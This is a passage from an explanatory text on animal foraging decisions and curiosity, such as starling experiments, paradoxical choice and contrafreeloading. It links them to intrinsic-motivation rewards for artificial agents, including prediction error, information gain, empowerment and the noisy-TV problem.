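Cuthill, Kacelnik and colleagues (1990), in *Starlings exploiting patches*, worked out when a bird should base its stay in a patch on recent journeys rather than on the average journey. It should do so only if journey times change as time passes, whatever the bird does, and successive journeys tend to be alike. If journey times instead change with a fixed probability per patch visit, the bird should use the average even when similar journeys come in runs, because it will make the same mixture of journeys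 however long it stays in each patch. Cuthill and colleagues also calculated that a bird that doesn't know how quickly conditions change does better overall by following recent journeys to some extent than by averaging.

### Starlings that went by the last journey

The same researchers tested starlings to see which of these they do. Twelve wild-caught birds, six in each of two experiments, lived in cages where they had to work for nearly all their food. To "travel", a bird flew back and forth between two perches 1.2 m apart, either 5 or 60 times. A computer picked the number at random for each journey. The bird then hopped on a perch beside a feeder to get portions of crumbs. In the first experiment, each portion took more hops than the one before. The first portion took one hop, the first five took 28 in total and the first seven took 106.

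Since the journeys were random, a bird that maximised its long-run rate would have taken the same number of portions after a short journey as after a long one. All six birds took more after a long journey, by 0.67 to 0.94 of a portion when the two journeys before it were the same. Changing one of those earlier journeys altered the number by at most 0.18, which was not significant. The birds also adjusted less than the marginal value theorem would require if the last journey were typical of the whole habitat, so their behaviour was closer to the middle row of the table than to the bottom one. In that example, the halfway rule loses only about 2% of the food when journeys are random.

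Crop capacity did not limit how much the birds took in the first experiment, so the effect of a long journey was not due to the crop having more time to empty. Large meals tended to follow large meals, which was already evidence against that explanation. In the second experiment, Cuthill and colleagues required five hops for every portion and cut off the supply after the fifth portion. The birds took all five portions on more than 85% of visits, whichever journey they had made, and usually left at once, although no signal marked the end.

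The second result also matches what a rate maximiser would do. When food comes steadily and then stops, the best visit is the same after a short journey as after a long one, so even a bird that relied entirely on its last journey would make no mistake. The result therefore doesn't mean that the birds understood the second set-up better.

Cuthill and colleagues thought that the birds might rely mostly on their memory of the latest journey. They could not rule out a small influence from older journeys, because short and long journeys alternated so often that the average of the older ones hardly varied. *Rate currencies and the foraging starling* (Bateson and Kacelnik, 1996) cites a later experiment in which journey length changed abruptly and stayed changed. Starlings then needed about six journeys to settle into a new pattern, so their memory covers more than the latest journey.

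Alternatively, the birds may have behaved as if something could interrupt their foraging at any moment, which would make the next few patches matter more than later ones. That would justify basing their behavior on the last journey only if successive journeys tended to be alike. Under either explanation, the birds' rule would suit a habitat where the recent past predicts the near future, but the experimenters had removed that predictability.

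### Averaging the wrong ratio

Starlings also depart from rate maximising in how they combine food with time. Like the pigeons waiting for water, they seem to average the rates of single trials. Suppose one option delivers an item of food after either 2 s or 18 s, with equal probability, and another always takes 10 s. The ratio of food to delay averages 0.28 items per second for the first option and is 0.1 for the second. A bird that chose by the average ratio would value the two equally only if the fixed delay were cut to 3.6 s.

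Weber's law and several other theories also predict a preference for variable delays, so Bateson and Kacelnik measured the size of the preference in six starlings. One coloured key brought five units of food after either 2.5 s or 60.5 s. The other brought the same amount after a fixed delay, which the experimenters shortened by a second when a bird rejected it twice running and lengthened when the bird chose it twice. A pause of 40 s followed every meal. Each theory predicts the fixed delay at which a bird should have no preference:

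| What the bird compares | Equivalent fixed delay |
|---|---|
| Long-run rate | 31.5 s |
| Average ratio, counting the whole trial | 20.7 s |
| Single remembered delays, with errors that follow Weber's law | 12.3 s |
| Average ratio, counting delay and feeding | 8.5 s |
| Average ratio, counting the delay only | 4.8 s |

The birds settled at an average of 5.6 s, which differed significantly from every rate or ratio prediction in the table except the last. The method seems sound, because the birds settled at 21.8 s when both keys should have been equal at 20 s, and no bird strongly preferred either key when the delay was held at the value that bird had reached.

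A version that adjusted the amount of food gave less precise support. One key brought two units after either 5 s or 20 s, and the other brought an adjustable amount after 20 s. The birds were indifferent when the second key brought 4.25 units. The average ratio predicts 5 units if only the delay counts and 4.64 if feeding time counts too, and the experiment could not distinguish these predictions. Long-run rate predicts between 2.3 and 3.2. An earlier attempt with larger amounts had failed because four of the six birds kept preferring the variable key however much food the other offered. The average ratio predicts indifference at about 21 units in that case, which may be more than a starling can eat at once.

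The birds therefore made two mistakes, averaging ratios instead of dividing total food by total time and ignoring the 40 s pause. The second is surprising because journey time clearly affects starlings foraging in patches. Bateson and Kacelnik point out that a journey comes between a decision and the next food, whereas the pause came after the food. Wild birds may never have to wait after eating before they can search again, so they may not have evolved sensitivity to such a wait.

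It is harder to explain why the birds averaged ratios. A one-trial memory would not explain it, because the fixed delay would then have hovered around 60.5 s. The birds also don't seem to store only a single ratio for each key, because the timing of their pecks during the wait shows that they remember the delays themselves. Fear of interruption is also an unlikely explanation, because the birds had been through thousands of trials that all ended in food.

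Bateson and Kacelnik found no advantage in averaging the ratios of food to time, though it may do little harm in nature. This average differs greatly from the ratio of average food to average time only when some waits are very short compared with others, such as 2.5 s and 60.5 s. In an earlier experiment, the starlings strongly preferred a mixture of those two waits to a fixed wait of 20 s. With the timings of the later experiment, the same preference would bring a bird 15% less food.

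### Food remembered from hungry days

The birds in these experiments misjudged time, but hunger can also affect what birds learn about a food. In *Energetic state during learning affects foraging choices in starlings*, Marsh, Schuck-Paim and Kacelnik (2004) trained twelve starlings to peck two coloured keys, one in sessions when the birds had gone without food and the other in sessions when they had already eaten. The keys always gave identical rewards, and the birds received the same number from each. When both keys later appeared together, the birds significantly preferred the one they had learned about when hungry.

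The birds lost nothing through that preference, because the rewards were the same. In *State-dependent learning and suboptimal choice*, Pompilio and Kacelnik made it disadvantageous by lengthening the delay at the key the birds had met when hungry. With a 10 s delay at both keys, the birds strongly preferred that key. They became indifferent only when its delay was 17.5 s, so at somewhat shorter delays they chose the slower source of the same food. If starlings value food by its amount divided by the delay, hunger during training had raised the key's value by 75%.

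Pompilio, Kacelnik and Spencer Behmer found the same effect in locusts. *Locust research could tell us why Elvis preferred peanut butter sandwiches* (2006) reports that the insects ate peppermint-flavoured grass when they were hungry and lemon-flavoured grass when they were less hungry, and afterwards behaved as if peppermint were better. Swapping the flavours reversed the preference, so it did not come from the taste of peppermint. The researchers call the mechanism state-dependent valuation. Because locusts are only distantly related to birds, the researchers suspect that the mechanism is a good solution to a common problem rather than an accident of how vertebrate brains evolved.

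Homeostatic reward could explain why a bird comes to value a key more if it met that key when hungry. The same food earns a hungrier bird more reward. If the bird stores the average reward for each key but not how hungry it was, the key it met when hungry ends up with the higher value. An artificial agent with the same reward would make the same mistake if its value function did not take its own deficit into account.

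Marsh and colleagues suggest that animals value a food source by the difference it made to their fitness when they used it. That would be a sensible guide if a bird is usually in a similar state whenever it meets a given food, such as a berry that it eats only in hard weather. It misleads the bird when an experimenter trains it on two foods, each in a different state, and then offers both foods in the same state.

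### When a choice only looks like an error

Before concluding that the animals in these experiments were wrong, a researcher has to check that the options were equivalent for the animal. *State-Dependent Decisions Cause Apparent Violations of Rationality in Animal Choice* (Schuck-Paim, Pompilio and Kacelnik, 2004) examined the finding that adding a poor third option changes an animal's preference between two good ones, which economists treat as irrational. An animal that has trained with a poor option may have eaten less and be hungrier. When the experimenters removed this difference in hunger in starlings, the effect disappeared. The birds' preferences had depended on their state, which is consistent with rational choice.

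*The value of initiating a pursuit in temporal decision-making* (Sutlief, Walters and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar argument about impatience. Animals and people often switch from a small, early reward to a larger, later one when the wait for both grows by the same amount. An agent that maximises its reward rate would also switch, though many researchers take this behaviour as a sign of irrationality. For example, if the choice is between 2 units after 2.5 s and 4.75 units after 8 s, with 1 s between trials, the small reward gives the higher rate, 0.57 units per second against 0.53. If both waits are 10 s longer, the large reward gives the higher rate, 0.25 against 0.15.

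Some impatience remains after this correction. In earlier experiments, animals were close to optimal when they could accept or forgo a single offer, but when they had to choose between two, they took the small, early reward too often. Sutlief and colleagues explain this difference with the malapportionment hypothesis, under which the animal gives too little weight to the time it spends outside the option in question but correctly judges the rate of reward during that time. This error would distort choices between two offers without affecting decisions to accept or forgo one.

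Suppose the same two rewards come with 10 s between trials, during which the animal earns 2 units. The true rates are 4/12.5 = 0.32 for the small reward and 6.75/18 = 0.375 for the large one, so the animal should wait for the large one. If it counts only a fifth of the time between trials and a fifth of the reward earned then, the small reward seems to give 2.4/4.5 = 0.53 and the large one 5.15/10, or about 0.52. The animal takes the small reward and earns 15% less than it could. When it meets either reward alone, it should accept if the reward's own rate (0.8 or 0.59) is higher than the rate of 0.2 it earns between trials. Counting a fifth of both time and reward leaves that 0.2 unchanged, so the animal correctly accepts both.

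The hypothesis fits the starlings' disregard for the 40 s pause, but not their averaging of ratios. A bird that left out the pause and otherwise calculated long-run rate would still have been indifferent at 31.5 s. The contrast behind the hypothesis also has exceptions. Great tits at the moving belt accepted some prey they should have refused, and rats showed similar biases in foraging and choice tasks.

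### Rules for food that comes one item at a time

Animals may be better at deciding whether to skip a single item than at choosing between two because they get more practice at it in the wild. In the prey model, a bird meets one item at a time and either attacks it or keeps searching. Kacelnik and his co-workers extended this idea in the sequential choice model. An animal that meets two items together responds to each as if it had met it alone and takes the one it responds to first, with no special procedure for comparing them.

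Suppose a starling pecks key A after 1 s or 3 s when it sees A alone, and key B after 2 s or 4 s when it sees B alone, with equal odds in each case. When it sees both keys, the response to A comes first in three of the four combinations, so the bird chooses A 75% of the time. It pecks after 1.75 s on average, compared with 2 s for A alone and 3 s for B alone. The model therefore uses response times to each key alone to predict both how strongly the bird prefers A and how quickly it chooses. If the bird instead deliberated between the keys, seeing both should slow it down.

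In this model, state-dependent valuation is harmful only when two foods from different circumstances appear side by side. One experiment with starlings supports the idea that such harm can be a side effect of something useful. The birds learned about options in two contexts, each with a better and a worse alternative. Some birds also saw a signal identifying the context. When the experimenters later presented two target options together, the birds that had seen the signal made more wrong choices. But the signal improved their decisions when they met items one at a time and could skip one and keep searching.

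### The best program for limited hardware

An agent is bounded if its planning, memory, senses, model of the world or learning time is too limited for it to behave optimally. A by-product account explains why a rule misfires, but it leaves open whether a bounded bird could have had a better one. Computer scientists have a precise standard for this. Russell and Subramanian, in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, define an agent as bounded-optimal if its program does at least as well in its environment as any other program that its hardware can run:

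best program = the program l, among all those that machine M can run, with the highest expected score in environment E

Bounded optimality ranks whole programs rather than single actions, so a bounded-optimal program may make poor choices in particular cases, as long as no other program that can run on the same machine scores higher overall. Russell and Subramanian contrast this definition with a standard under which an agent only has to reach the right answer eventually. A chess program could meet that standard and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move. They also reject the idea that an agent should calculate the best amount of thinking before each decision, because this calculation also takes time and can be harder than the original problem.

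McNamara and Houston in 2009, and Tim Fawcett and colleagues in 2014, made the related argument to biologists that natural selection acts on decision rules across the complex, changing conditions an animal lives in. A rule that does well in those conditions may therefore look foolish in a simple laboratory task.

The table of journeys shows how this might apply to the starlings. Suppose a bird's brain can run only the three rules in the table and cannot tell which habitat it is in. If random journeys make up less than about 69% of its time, it gains most by using only the last journey to decide how long to stay. Between 69% and 92% the halfway rule is best, and above 92% the fixed stay is best. A bird that followed the halfway rule in a cage with random journeys would gain less there than it could, but that rule might still be the best one available to it over its whole life.

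The same calculation shows how easily the idea could become unfalsifiable, because each of the three rules is best for some mixture of habitats, just as an ecologist can usually find some currency that fits. To claim that the starlings are bounded-optimal, someone would have to measure how journey times vary in the wild and what a starling can remember, and then show that no other feasible rule yields more food. No one has shown this for any of the behaviour described here. The case is particularly weak for the averaging of ratios, because the birds remember the separate delays they would need for a better calculation. Still, as Bateson and Kacelnik allow, the birds might be limited by the calculation itself rather than by memory.

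Two proposed tests could separate the explanations. Cuthill and colleagues suggested using coloured lights to show a bird how long its next journey will be. If the bird relies on its last journey only because it has no better forecast, it should stop doing so once it has the lights. If it continues after long practice with the lights, either the rule is fixed or the bird cannot use the extra information. Bateson and Kacelnik proposed timing the intervals between finds in the wild and calculating how much food a bird would lose by averaging ratios. A large loss would count against the view that this habit is harmless in nature.

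The sequential choice model needs a different test. Suppose a starling learns about two keys with a 10 s delay, one alongside a 5 s key and the other alongside a 20 s key. If it compares delays when it chooses, it has no reason to prefer either 10 s key. If it learned each key's value in context, it should prefer the one trained alongside the 20 s key, which was the better of its pair, and it should already peck that key faster when each key appears alone.

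Bounded optimality predicts that species that evolved where journeys vary at random will give less weight to the last journey than species that evolved where good and bad conditions come in long spells. Before testing real animals, experimenters could simulate selection on foragers with equally small memories in each kind of habitat and see which rule emerges. If real animals from both habitats gave the last journey the same weight, that would be evidence against the claim that selection tuned the rule to the habitat.

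## Exploration and information as rewards in animals and machines

A starling that decides how long to stay in a patch based on its last journey has learned about its habitat simply by feeding. Animals also explore when exploring brings them no food, and some give up food to explore. Clark Hull's theory that animals act to reduce drives, which dominated the psychology of motivation in the 1940s, could explain such exploration only as a learned reward.

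### Monkeys with puzzles and rats in mazes

In 1950 the psychologist Harry Harlow reported that rhesus monkeys would take apart mechanical puzzles made of metal catches, even though this brought them no food. In their 2024 review of research on animal curiosity, *To know or not to know?*, Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues note that monkeys returned to such puzzles over many days. Rats also learn the layout of a maze that contains no food and spend more time in its unfamiliar parts.

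In 1930 Henry Nissen found that rats would cross an electrified grid to reach a maze with unfamiliar objects in it. *How Intrinsic Motivation Underlies Embodied Open-Ended Behavior* (Moreno-Bote, Haefner and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer experiment in which rats preferred exploring mazes to staying in a home cage with free food.

Psychologists first responded by proposing new drives, including Harlow's drive to manipulate and Montgomery's drive to explore. Oudeyer and Kaplan, in *How can we define intrinsic motivation?*, recount Robert White's 1959 objection that these drives don't correspond to any shortage in the body. Eating relieves such a shortage, but a monkey's body lacks nothing when it has no puzzle, so calling its interest in puzzles a drive names the behaviour without explaining it.

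Hull's supporters could still explain the monkeys' behavior by learned reward, because a laboratory monkey has been finding food by handling things all its life. But learned rewards fade without food, and the monkeys kept solving the puzzles for days. In 1954 Myers and Miller looked for a learned drive in rats that had found food by moving from one compartment to another. Well-fed rats with no such history also learned to press a bar that let them into the other compartment.

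Later theories tried to specify what makes something interesting. One proposed that people act to reduce uncertainty, but they also seek it out. Daniel Berlyne observed that moderately novel situations were the most rewarding. He attributed exploration mainly to properties such as novelty, surprise and complexity, all of which depend on comparing one piece of information with another.

### The value of trying an unknown site

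Exploration can be intrinsically motivated and still pay for itself in food. Suppose a bird has a feeding site that yields 5 items a day. It notices another site that yields 10 a day with probability 0.3 and otherwise nothing, and neither site ever changes. A day at the new site yields 3 items on average, so trying it costs 2. If the site is good, the bird gains 5 extra items on every later day. If the site is bad, the bird goes back to the old one and loses nothing more. The expected gain is therefore 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 items for each later day:

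value of one trial = 1.5 × (number of later days) − 2

| Days left, including the trial | Stay at the known site | Try the new site once |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 15 | 16 |
| 10 | 50 | 61.5 |

The trial is worth making when at least three days remain. Seven in ten birds that try will find nothing, so a researcher who watched only a few of them might conclude that the birds had made a mistake.

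All of the trial's value comes from the bird's freedom to act on what it finds. If it had to return to the old site whatever happened, the trial would only reduce its intake by 2 items. The trial is also worth less if the habitat changes. Suppose a good site had a one-half chance each night of failing permanently, and the bird could see from a distance that it had failed. The later gains would then total less than 1.5 items however long the bird lived, so the trial would never be worthwhile.

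A bird that discounts future food by more than about 43% a day should not try the new site either, because the later gains shrink too fast to make up for the food lost by exploring. If the bird does not look ahead at all, an internal reward for novelty worth more than 2 food items would get it to explore. But this reward would also make it explore on its last two days, when exploring loses food.

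John Krebs, Alejandro Kacelnik and Peter Taylor tested this kind of reasoning with great tits in 1978. The birds could feed at two places, each with its own fixed probability of giving food, and could learn the probabilities only by trying. They sampled both places at first and then fed almost entirely at the better one. They sampled for longer when the two probabilities were closer together, and their sampling periods were close to the length that would have brought them the most food.

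Places that yield food at similar rates need more sampling to tell apart. Suppose one perch yields food on 50% of hops and another on 10%. After ten hops on each, the poorer perch will have yielded food at least as often as the better one only about 3% of the time. If the rates are 30% and 20%, the figure is about 40%. But an animal that chooses the wrong perch then loses only one item in ten hops on average, so long sampling is worthwhile only if many hops remain.

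The great tits' behaviour fits the functional account but doesn't show what the birds find rewarding. A bird rewarded only by food could sample both places if it looked far enough ahead, while one that found information rewarding could do so without looking ahead. To distinguish these possibilities, experimenters have given animals chances to gain information or expend effort for no extra food.

### Working for food that is also free

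Many animals will work for food while the same food is freely available beside them. Researchers call this contrafreeloading and have reported it in rats, pigeons, pigs, maned wolves and grizzly bears, among others. It seems to contradict the prey model, in which extra handling time makes food less profitable.

Ian Inglis and colleagues reviewed the experiments and listed five explanations. Training might have turned the work into a learned reward, or left the animals wary of food that appeared in an unfamiliar place. Animals might enjoy any change in what they sense, or they might find effort satisfying. The fifth explanation, information primacy, is that an animal that works for food learns about a source it may need later. This is the value-of-information argument again, with the free food as the known site. It predicts that hungry animals will contrafreeload less, because delaying a meal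 harms them more.

Tao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Contrafreeloading and its influencing factors in budgerigars (Melopsittacus undulatus)*, tested twelve budgerigars. In each ten-minute trial, a bird chose between two of three clear plastic containers. One held uncovered seed, another held seed under wood shavings, and the hardest had plastic wrap over the shavings. Six birds had trained for a week to open the containers. The researchers tested each bird after free feeding and after 4 and 8 hours without food.

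When the birds had not gone without food, they went first to the harder container of the pair in 31 trials and to the easier one in 25, a difference that was not significant. Tao and colleagues nevertheless classed six birds as strong contrafreeloaders because those birds spent more than half their feeder time at the harder container, while one bird spent none there. The criterion is lenient, since about half of a group with no preference would meet it. Time is also a doubtful measure of preference because the harder container takes longer to open. Budgerigars spent time at the hardest container in 99 trials and failed to reach the food in 56 of them.

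Hunger reduced the share of time that the budgerigars spent at the hardest container, as information primacy predicts. But a hungry bird with no interest in information would also choose the quicker meal. The birds could see the seed through the plastic, so digging could teach them little except how hard it was to reach. Their behavior is better evidence against a strict preference for easy food than for any particular explanation of contrafreeloading. Experiments in which effort plays no part provide stronger evidence about whether animals value information.

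### Starlings that pay for useless news

Thomas Zentall and his collaborators offered pigeons two options, both followed by a delay. One gave food on 20% of trials and immediately showed a signal indicating whether food was coming. The other gave food on 50% of trials and left the bird uncertain until the end. The pigeons preferred the 20% option, although they could not act on the information.

Vasconcelos, Monteiro and Kacelnik (2015), in *Irrational choice and the value of information*, found the same in starlings. The birds pecked one of two white keys, which then changed colour for 10 s. After the informative key, one colour always preceded food and the other never did. After the uninformative key, both colours preceded food half the time. When the informative key led to food 20% of the time, the six starlings chose it on 99.9% of trials. They still chose it almost always when its chance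 of food fell to 10%, forgoing 80% of the food they could have had. At 5%, they chose it on about 75% of trials on average, with large differences between birds. When it never led to food, they switched to the other key.

The birds knew what the colours meant. When the experimenters let them choose between the colours directly, the birds preferred the colour that guaranteed food to the uncertain colours on 83–89% of trials, and chose the colour that guaranteed no food on only 4–6%.

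Vasconcelos and colleagues explain the preference by comparing a trial with a hunt. A predator searches for s seconds and chases its prey for t seconds, with probability p of catching it. Leaving out the time it takes to eat, its rate of capture is

p / (s + t)

If the predator can see at once that the prey will escape, it gives up. Only successful chases then take time, and the rate rises to

p / (s + pt)

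If the predator also leaves the search out of its reckoning, p cancels and the rate is 1/t. An informative prey is then as good as a certain one, however rarely it is caught. For the starlings, t was 10 s and the pause between trials was 25 s, which gives these rates:

| What the bird counts | Informative key, 20% | Uninformative key, 50% |
|---|---|---|
| All the time in a trial | 0.34 rewards a minute | 0.86 |
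| All except waits it knows to be fruitless | 0.44 | 0.86 |
| Neither fruitless waits nor pauses | 6.0 | 3.0 |

Only the bottom row predicts what the starlings did. So the birds must also ignore the pauses, as starlings had in Bateson and Kacelnik's earlier experiments. Vasconcelos and colleagues argue that the same preference would get an animal more food in the wild, where a predator can abandon a hopeless chase. With these probabilities and a 10 s chase, that is true only if the next prey takes less than about 3.3 s to find. Where prey takes longer to find, a starling with this preference would get less food, even though it could abandon hopeless chases.

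A second experiment tested whether the timing of the signal mattered. For one group of starlings, the signal on the informative key came after the 10 s delay instead of before it. These birds almost never chose that key. The signal was as reliable as before, but the birds could no longer use it to learn during the wait that no food was coming. For another group, the experimenters removed the signal for food and kept only the one for no food. These birds at first preferred the key that gave more food, but as they learned, they switched to the informative key. They ended up choosing it on about 98% of trials and so got less food than they had at the start.

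The group without a food signal helps test a rival explanation, that animals choose the informative option because they enjoy good news. On that account, a signal that always precedes food becomes a learned reward, and the signal for no food is not unpleasant enough to cancel it. The starlings did not need a visible food signal to choose the informative option, and neither do rats. Pigeons, however, do not seem willing to work for signals that predict only bad outcomes. Ajuwon and colleagues conclude that both processes may operate at once.

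Species also differ in how much food they will give up for advance information. Ojeda, Murphy and Kacelnik, in *Paradoxical choice in rats*, found that rats sacrificed up to 20% of their potential food for it but reversed their preference when it meant losing 60%. Ajuwon and colleagues, in *Do goldfish like to be informed?*, found that goldfish showed no preference for advance information. Goldfish learn associations readily, so ordinary learning about signals may not be enough to produce the preference. In monkeys, the midbrain dopamine neurons that respond to juice also respond to cues that bring advance information, which is the most direct evidence that a brain can treat information as a reward.

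### Does uncertainty itself make animals seek food?

In *How foraging works*, Anselme and Güntürkün (2019) propose that uncertainty about food strengthens an animal's motivation to seek it, whether or not there is anything to learn. This differs from the view that information is valuable because it ends uncertainty, which predicts that animals will work hardest where there is most to find out. They call the effect incentive hope, as distinct from the wanting an animal has for food it can be sure of. Hope makes the animal search longer and harder, which protects it from starving when many of its attempts fail.

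Ecologists have often found that small birds carry more fat when their food is unpredictable. Dominant greenfinches, for example, keep low-ranking ones away from the most reliable feeding sites, and the low-ranking birds are heavier. Psychologists have found that rats and pigeons often respond more to a signal when food follows it only sometimes than when food always follows it. Anselme and Güntürkün attribute both effects to the same mechanism involving dopamine.

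A pure value-of-information account has difficulty explaining the psychological findings. When a light precedes food at random on half the trials, a well-trained rat has nothing left to learn that could improve its choices, yet it may respond more vigorously than when food is certain. Incentive hope does not so easily explain why the great tits stopped visiting the poorer perch once they had finished sampling, even though the reward for each hop was still uncertain. Perhaps uncertainty about the next reward affects how hard an animal works, while uncertainty about which place is better affects where it goes. Anselme and Güntürkün say that the extra effort does not imply a preference for uncertainty, so starlings that choose the informative key are not evidence against incentive hope.

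The link to body fat is weaker. Birds in unpredictable conditions sometimes fatten without eating more, apparently by using less energy. Crows and magpies lost weight when their food became unpredictable, while Siberian jays gained it. Anselme and Güntürkün suggest that large birds in mild climates need smaller fat reserves because they can survive a day or two without food, but this explains the fat's function without showing that hope produced it. Other psychologists have attributed the extra responding to frustration after unrewarded trials, or to greater attention to unreliable signals.

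Their simulation, in which foragers with incentive hope ate more and stored more energy, also scattered food at random, whereas natural food tends to be clumped. In a clumped habitat, a forager that finds no food in one place learns something about the places nearby, so an experimenter would have to separate the effects of learning from those of hope.

### Five exploration rewards for machines

Designers of artificial agents have had to specify exactly what counts as interesting. Oudeyer and Kaplan use Berlyne's idea to define a reward as intrinsic if it depends on comparisons between pieces of information, such as a prediction and an outcome, regardless of what the information is about. This definition includes a reward for surprise but excludes a reward for a full battery.

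The simplest exploration reward depends on a count of visits. If N(s) is the number of times the agent has been in state s, a common choice is

reward = β / √N(s)

With β = 1, the first visit earns a reward of 1, the fourth 0.5 and the hundredth 0.1. The formula fails when an agent never meets exactly the same state twice, as with a robot's camera images. *Incremental learning of skill collections based on intrinsic motivation* instead compares each new state with the ten most similar recorded states and subtracts more from the reward the closer they are. Other designs use the time since the last visit, which suits food that grows back.

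Prediction error rewards an agent for being surprised. The agent predicts what it will observe next, and its reward is the size of its mistake:

reward = (observation − prediction)²

Learning progress rewards the agent for becoming less wrong:

reward = earlier prediction error − present prediction error

*Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development* (Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner, 2007) describes a system called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. It directs a robot to whatever it is currently learning fastest, so the robot moves away from both what it has mastered and what it cannot yet learn.

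Information gain measures the reduction in an agent's uncertainty. If the agent thinks that one of two possibilities is true with probability p, its uncertainty in bits is the entropy

H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

and its reward for an observation is H before minus H after. The bird that gives a new site a 0.3 chance of being good has 0.88 bits of uncertainty. One day there removes all of it and earns 0.88, and a second day earns nothing. Information gain takes no account of what the news is worth. A site that yields either 4 or 0 items, with the same odds, would also earn 0.88 bits, although neither result could persuade the bird to leave a site that yields 5.

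Empowerment rewards control instead of knowledge. It is the greatest amount of information that an agent's actions can carry about the state that follows:

empowerment = highest value, over all ways of choosing actions, of H(next state) − H(next state, given the action)

Empowerment is 2 bits at a crossroads where four moves lead reliably to four different places, and 1 bit at a dead end where the agent can only stay or go back. An agent that already knows the crossroads perfectly still receives 2 bits there, so empowerment rewards it for staying where it has options but gives it no particular reason to visit places it has never seen.

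### The noisy screen

Pure noise defeats some of these rewards. Suppose an agent can look at either a puzzle or a screen. Its prediction error for the puzzle starts at 1 and halves with each look. The screen shows 0 or 1 at random, so the best possible prediction is 0.5 and the squared error is always 0.25. The agent gets one of the following rewards for each look:

| Look | Puzzle, prediction error | Screen, prediction error | Puzzle, learning progress | Screen, learning progress |
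|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 1 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 2nd | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3rd | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0 |
| 4th | 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.063 | 0 |

An agent rewarded for prediction error leaves the puzzle after two or three looks and watches the screen forever. More training cannot help, because the agent already predicts the screen as well as possible. Rewarding learning progress instead avoids this problem in this example. In practice, the agent has to estimate its progress from a limited number of errors, and a lucky run of guesses can look like improvement for a while.

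A reward based on visit counts keeps the agent watching the screen if every random picture counts as a new state. Rewarding empowerment avoids this problem because the agent's actions don't affect what the screen shows.

An agent rewarded for information gain can get stuck watching noise. Moreno-Bote and colleagues give the example of someone who does not know that a television is showing noise and watches it indefinitely in the hope of learning something. An ideal learner that considered from the start that the television might be showing only noise would become more and more confident of this, and its information gains would fall towards zero. An agent that never considers this possibility can still get stuck, as can one whose designer approximates information gain by the unpredictability of the next state, because noise is then rewarding in itself. Moreno-Bote and colleagues use this approximation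 to make the calculation manageable.

*Embracing curiosity eliminates the exploration-exploitation dilemma* (Peterson and Verstynen, 2022, preprint) adds a boredom threshold. The value of an observation is how much it changes the agent's memory, and the agent stops exploring something once this value falls below the threshold. The agent seeks information when information was recently worth more than reward, and seeks reward otherwise. In simulated choices between options with unknown rewards, this rule earned as much as standard methods or slightly more. It did much better when the best option at first seemed to get worse, while the other methods did little better than chance in that case.

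The rule compares information with food on a single scale. If a designer counts food in half-pellets, every food reward doubles and the agent explores less, although nothing in its world has changed. Peterson and Verstynen assume that information and reward matter equally for survival, but this does not determine how many pellets a bit of information is worth. In the example of the two feeding sites, that number depends on how many days the bird has left.

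### Average food and reliable food

An agent that seeks only information may still collect a lot of food. In *Information-Seeking Decision Strategies Mitigate Risk in Dynamic, Uncertain Environments*, Barendregt, Gold and colleagues (2025) compared simulated foragers that maximised reward with others that maximised information gain. One of two patches was better, and the better patch could change after each choice. At each of ten steps, a forager could either make an observation that was right 75% of the time or choose a patch. A choice brought a gain or loss of 100, but this result was an unreliable clue to whether the choice had been right. Both kinds of forager planned by working backwards from the last step.

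The reward seekers and information seekers behaved similarly. Both stopped making separate observations when patches rarely changed and results were reliable, because choosing a patch then gave them enough information. The reward seekers earned more on average, by about a quarter to a third of the reward for one correct choice. The information seekers' earnings varied less, and the ratio of their average earnings to the standard deviation was higher across a broad range of conditions. When the foragers ignored the future completely, the information seekers earned more on average in the most changeable or unreliable habitats, because the reward seekers never made separate observations.

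As in the energy budget rule, whether steadier earnings are better depends on how much the forager needs. Suppose earnings follow a bell curve, and a reward seeker averages 300 with a standard deviation of 200, while an information seeker averages 270 with a standard deviation of 100. If survival takes 100, the reward seeker survives 84% of the time and the information seeker 96%. If survival takes 350, the reward seeker survives 40% of the time and the information seeker 21%.

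The design of the task also helped the information seekers. A wrong choice was as informative as a right one, so information gave them no reason to choose the patch they believed to be better. Yet the model's rule for updating beliefs is based on the assumption that they chose that patch. A real agent with no interest in food would need some other reason to pick the richer patch.

### Is food only a means?

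Moreno-Bote and colleagues reverse the usual relation between food and curiosity. Most theories treat exploration as a way to get more reward later. They propose that a single intrinsic aim lies at the top, and that an animal eats and drinks so that it can continue to pursue that aim. Their preferred version is the maximum occupancy principle, under which an agent seeks the greatest variety of future actions and states:

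value = sum over future steps of γᵗ × [H(action) + α × H(next state)]

Here t is the number of steps ahead, γ is the discount factor and α is the weight on unpredictable results. They show that changing α and the definition of a state gives approximations to empowerment and information gain. If α is negative, for example, the agent favours actions with predictable results, as an agent maximising empowerment does.

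An agent with this aim will seek food even though the formula doesn't include food. Suppose it has energy for ten more steps and gets 1 bit per step by wandering at random. If it wanders until it dies, it collects 10 bits. If it walks straight to food for four steps, it collects nothing on the way but then has enough energy to wander for another 20 steps and collect 20 bits. Without discounting, it should go and eat. Hunger and thirst serve as warnings that the agent is approaching a state where it can no longer act.

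Moreno-Bote and colleagues argue that maximising an ordinary reward reduces behaviour to a fixed routine. In their example, a simulated four-legged creature rewarded for moving right learns only to run to the right, while one that follows the occupancy principle walks, turns and jumps. This criticism is fair for a reward for a single thing, but less convincing for rewards that depend on bodily state, since an agent with homeostatic needs switches between food and water and stops when it has had enough. Moreno-Bote and colleagues acknowledge that the occupancy principle has its own trap, since a gambler following it would never leave a roulette wheel with countless possible bets.

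The animal experiments do not settle which aim comes first. Rats that stop choosing information when it means losing 60% of their food may value food for its own sake or because it lets them keep exploring. Reproduction is a harder case for the second explanation. A Pacific salmon stops feeding, swims upriver, spawns and dies, which can be explained by selection for offspring but not by an aim of keeping as many future options open as possible.

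## Why selection rewards things other than fitness

Selection for offspring explains why a salmon swims upriver to spawn, but it doesn't follow that the salmon wants offspring. Although selection favors animals that leave more descendants, an animal that wanted only descendants would not do better than one that also wanted food, sweetness and novelty. The usual explanation starts from the fact that an animal can learn little from its own reproduction.

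### What one life can teach

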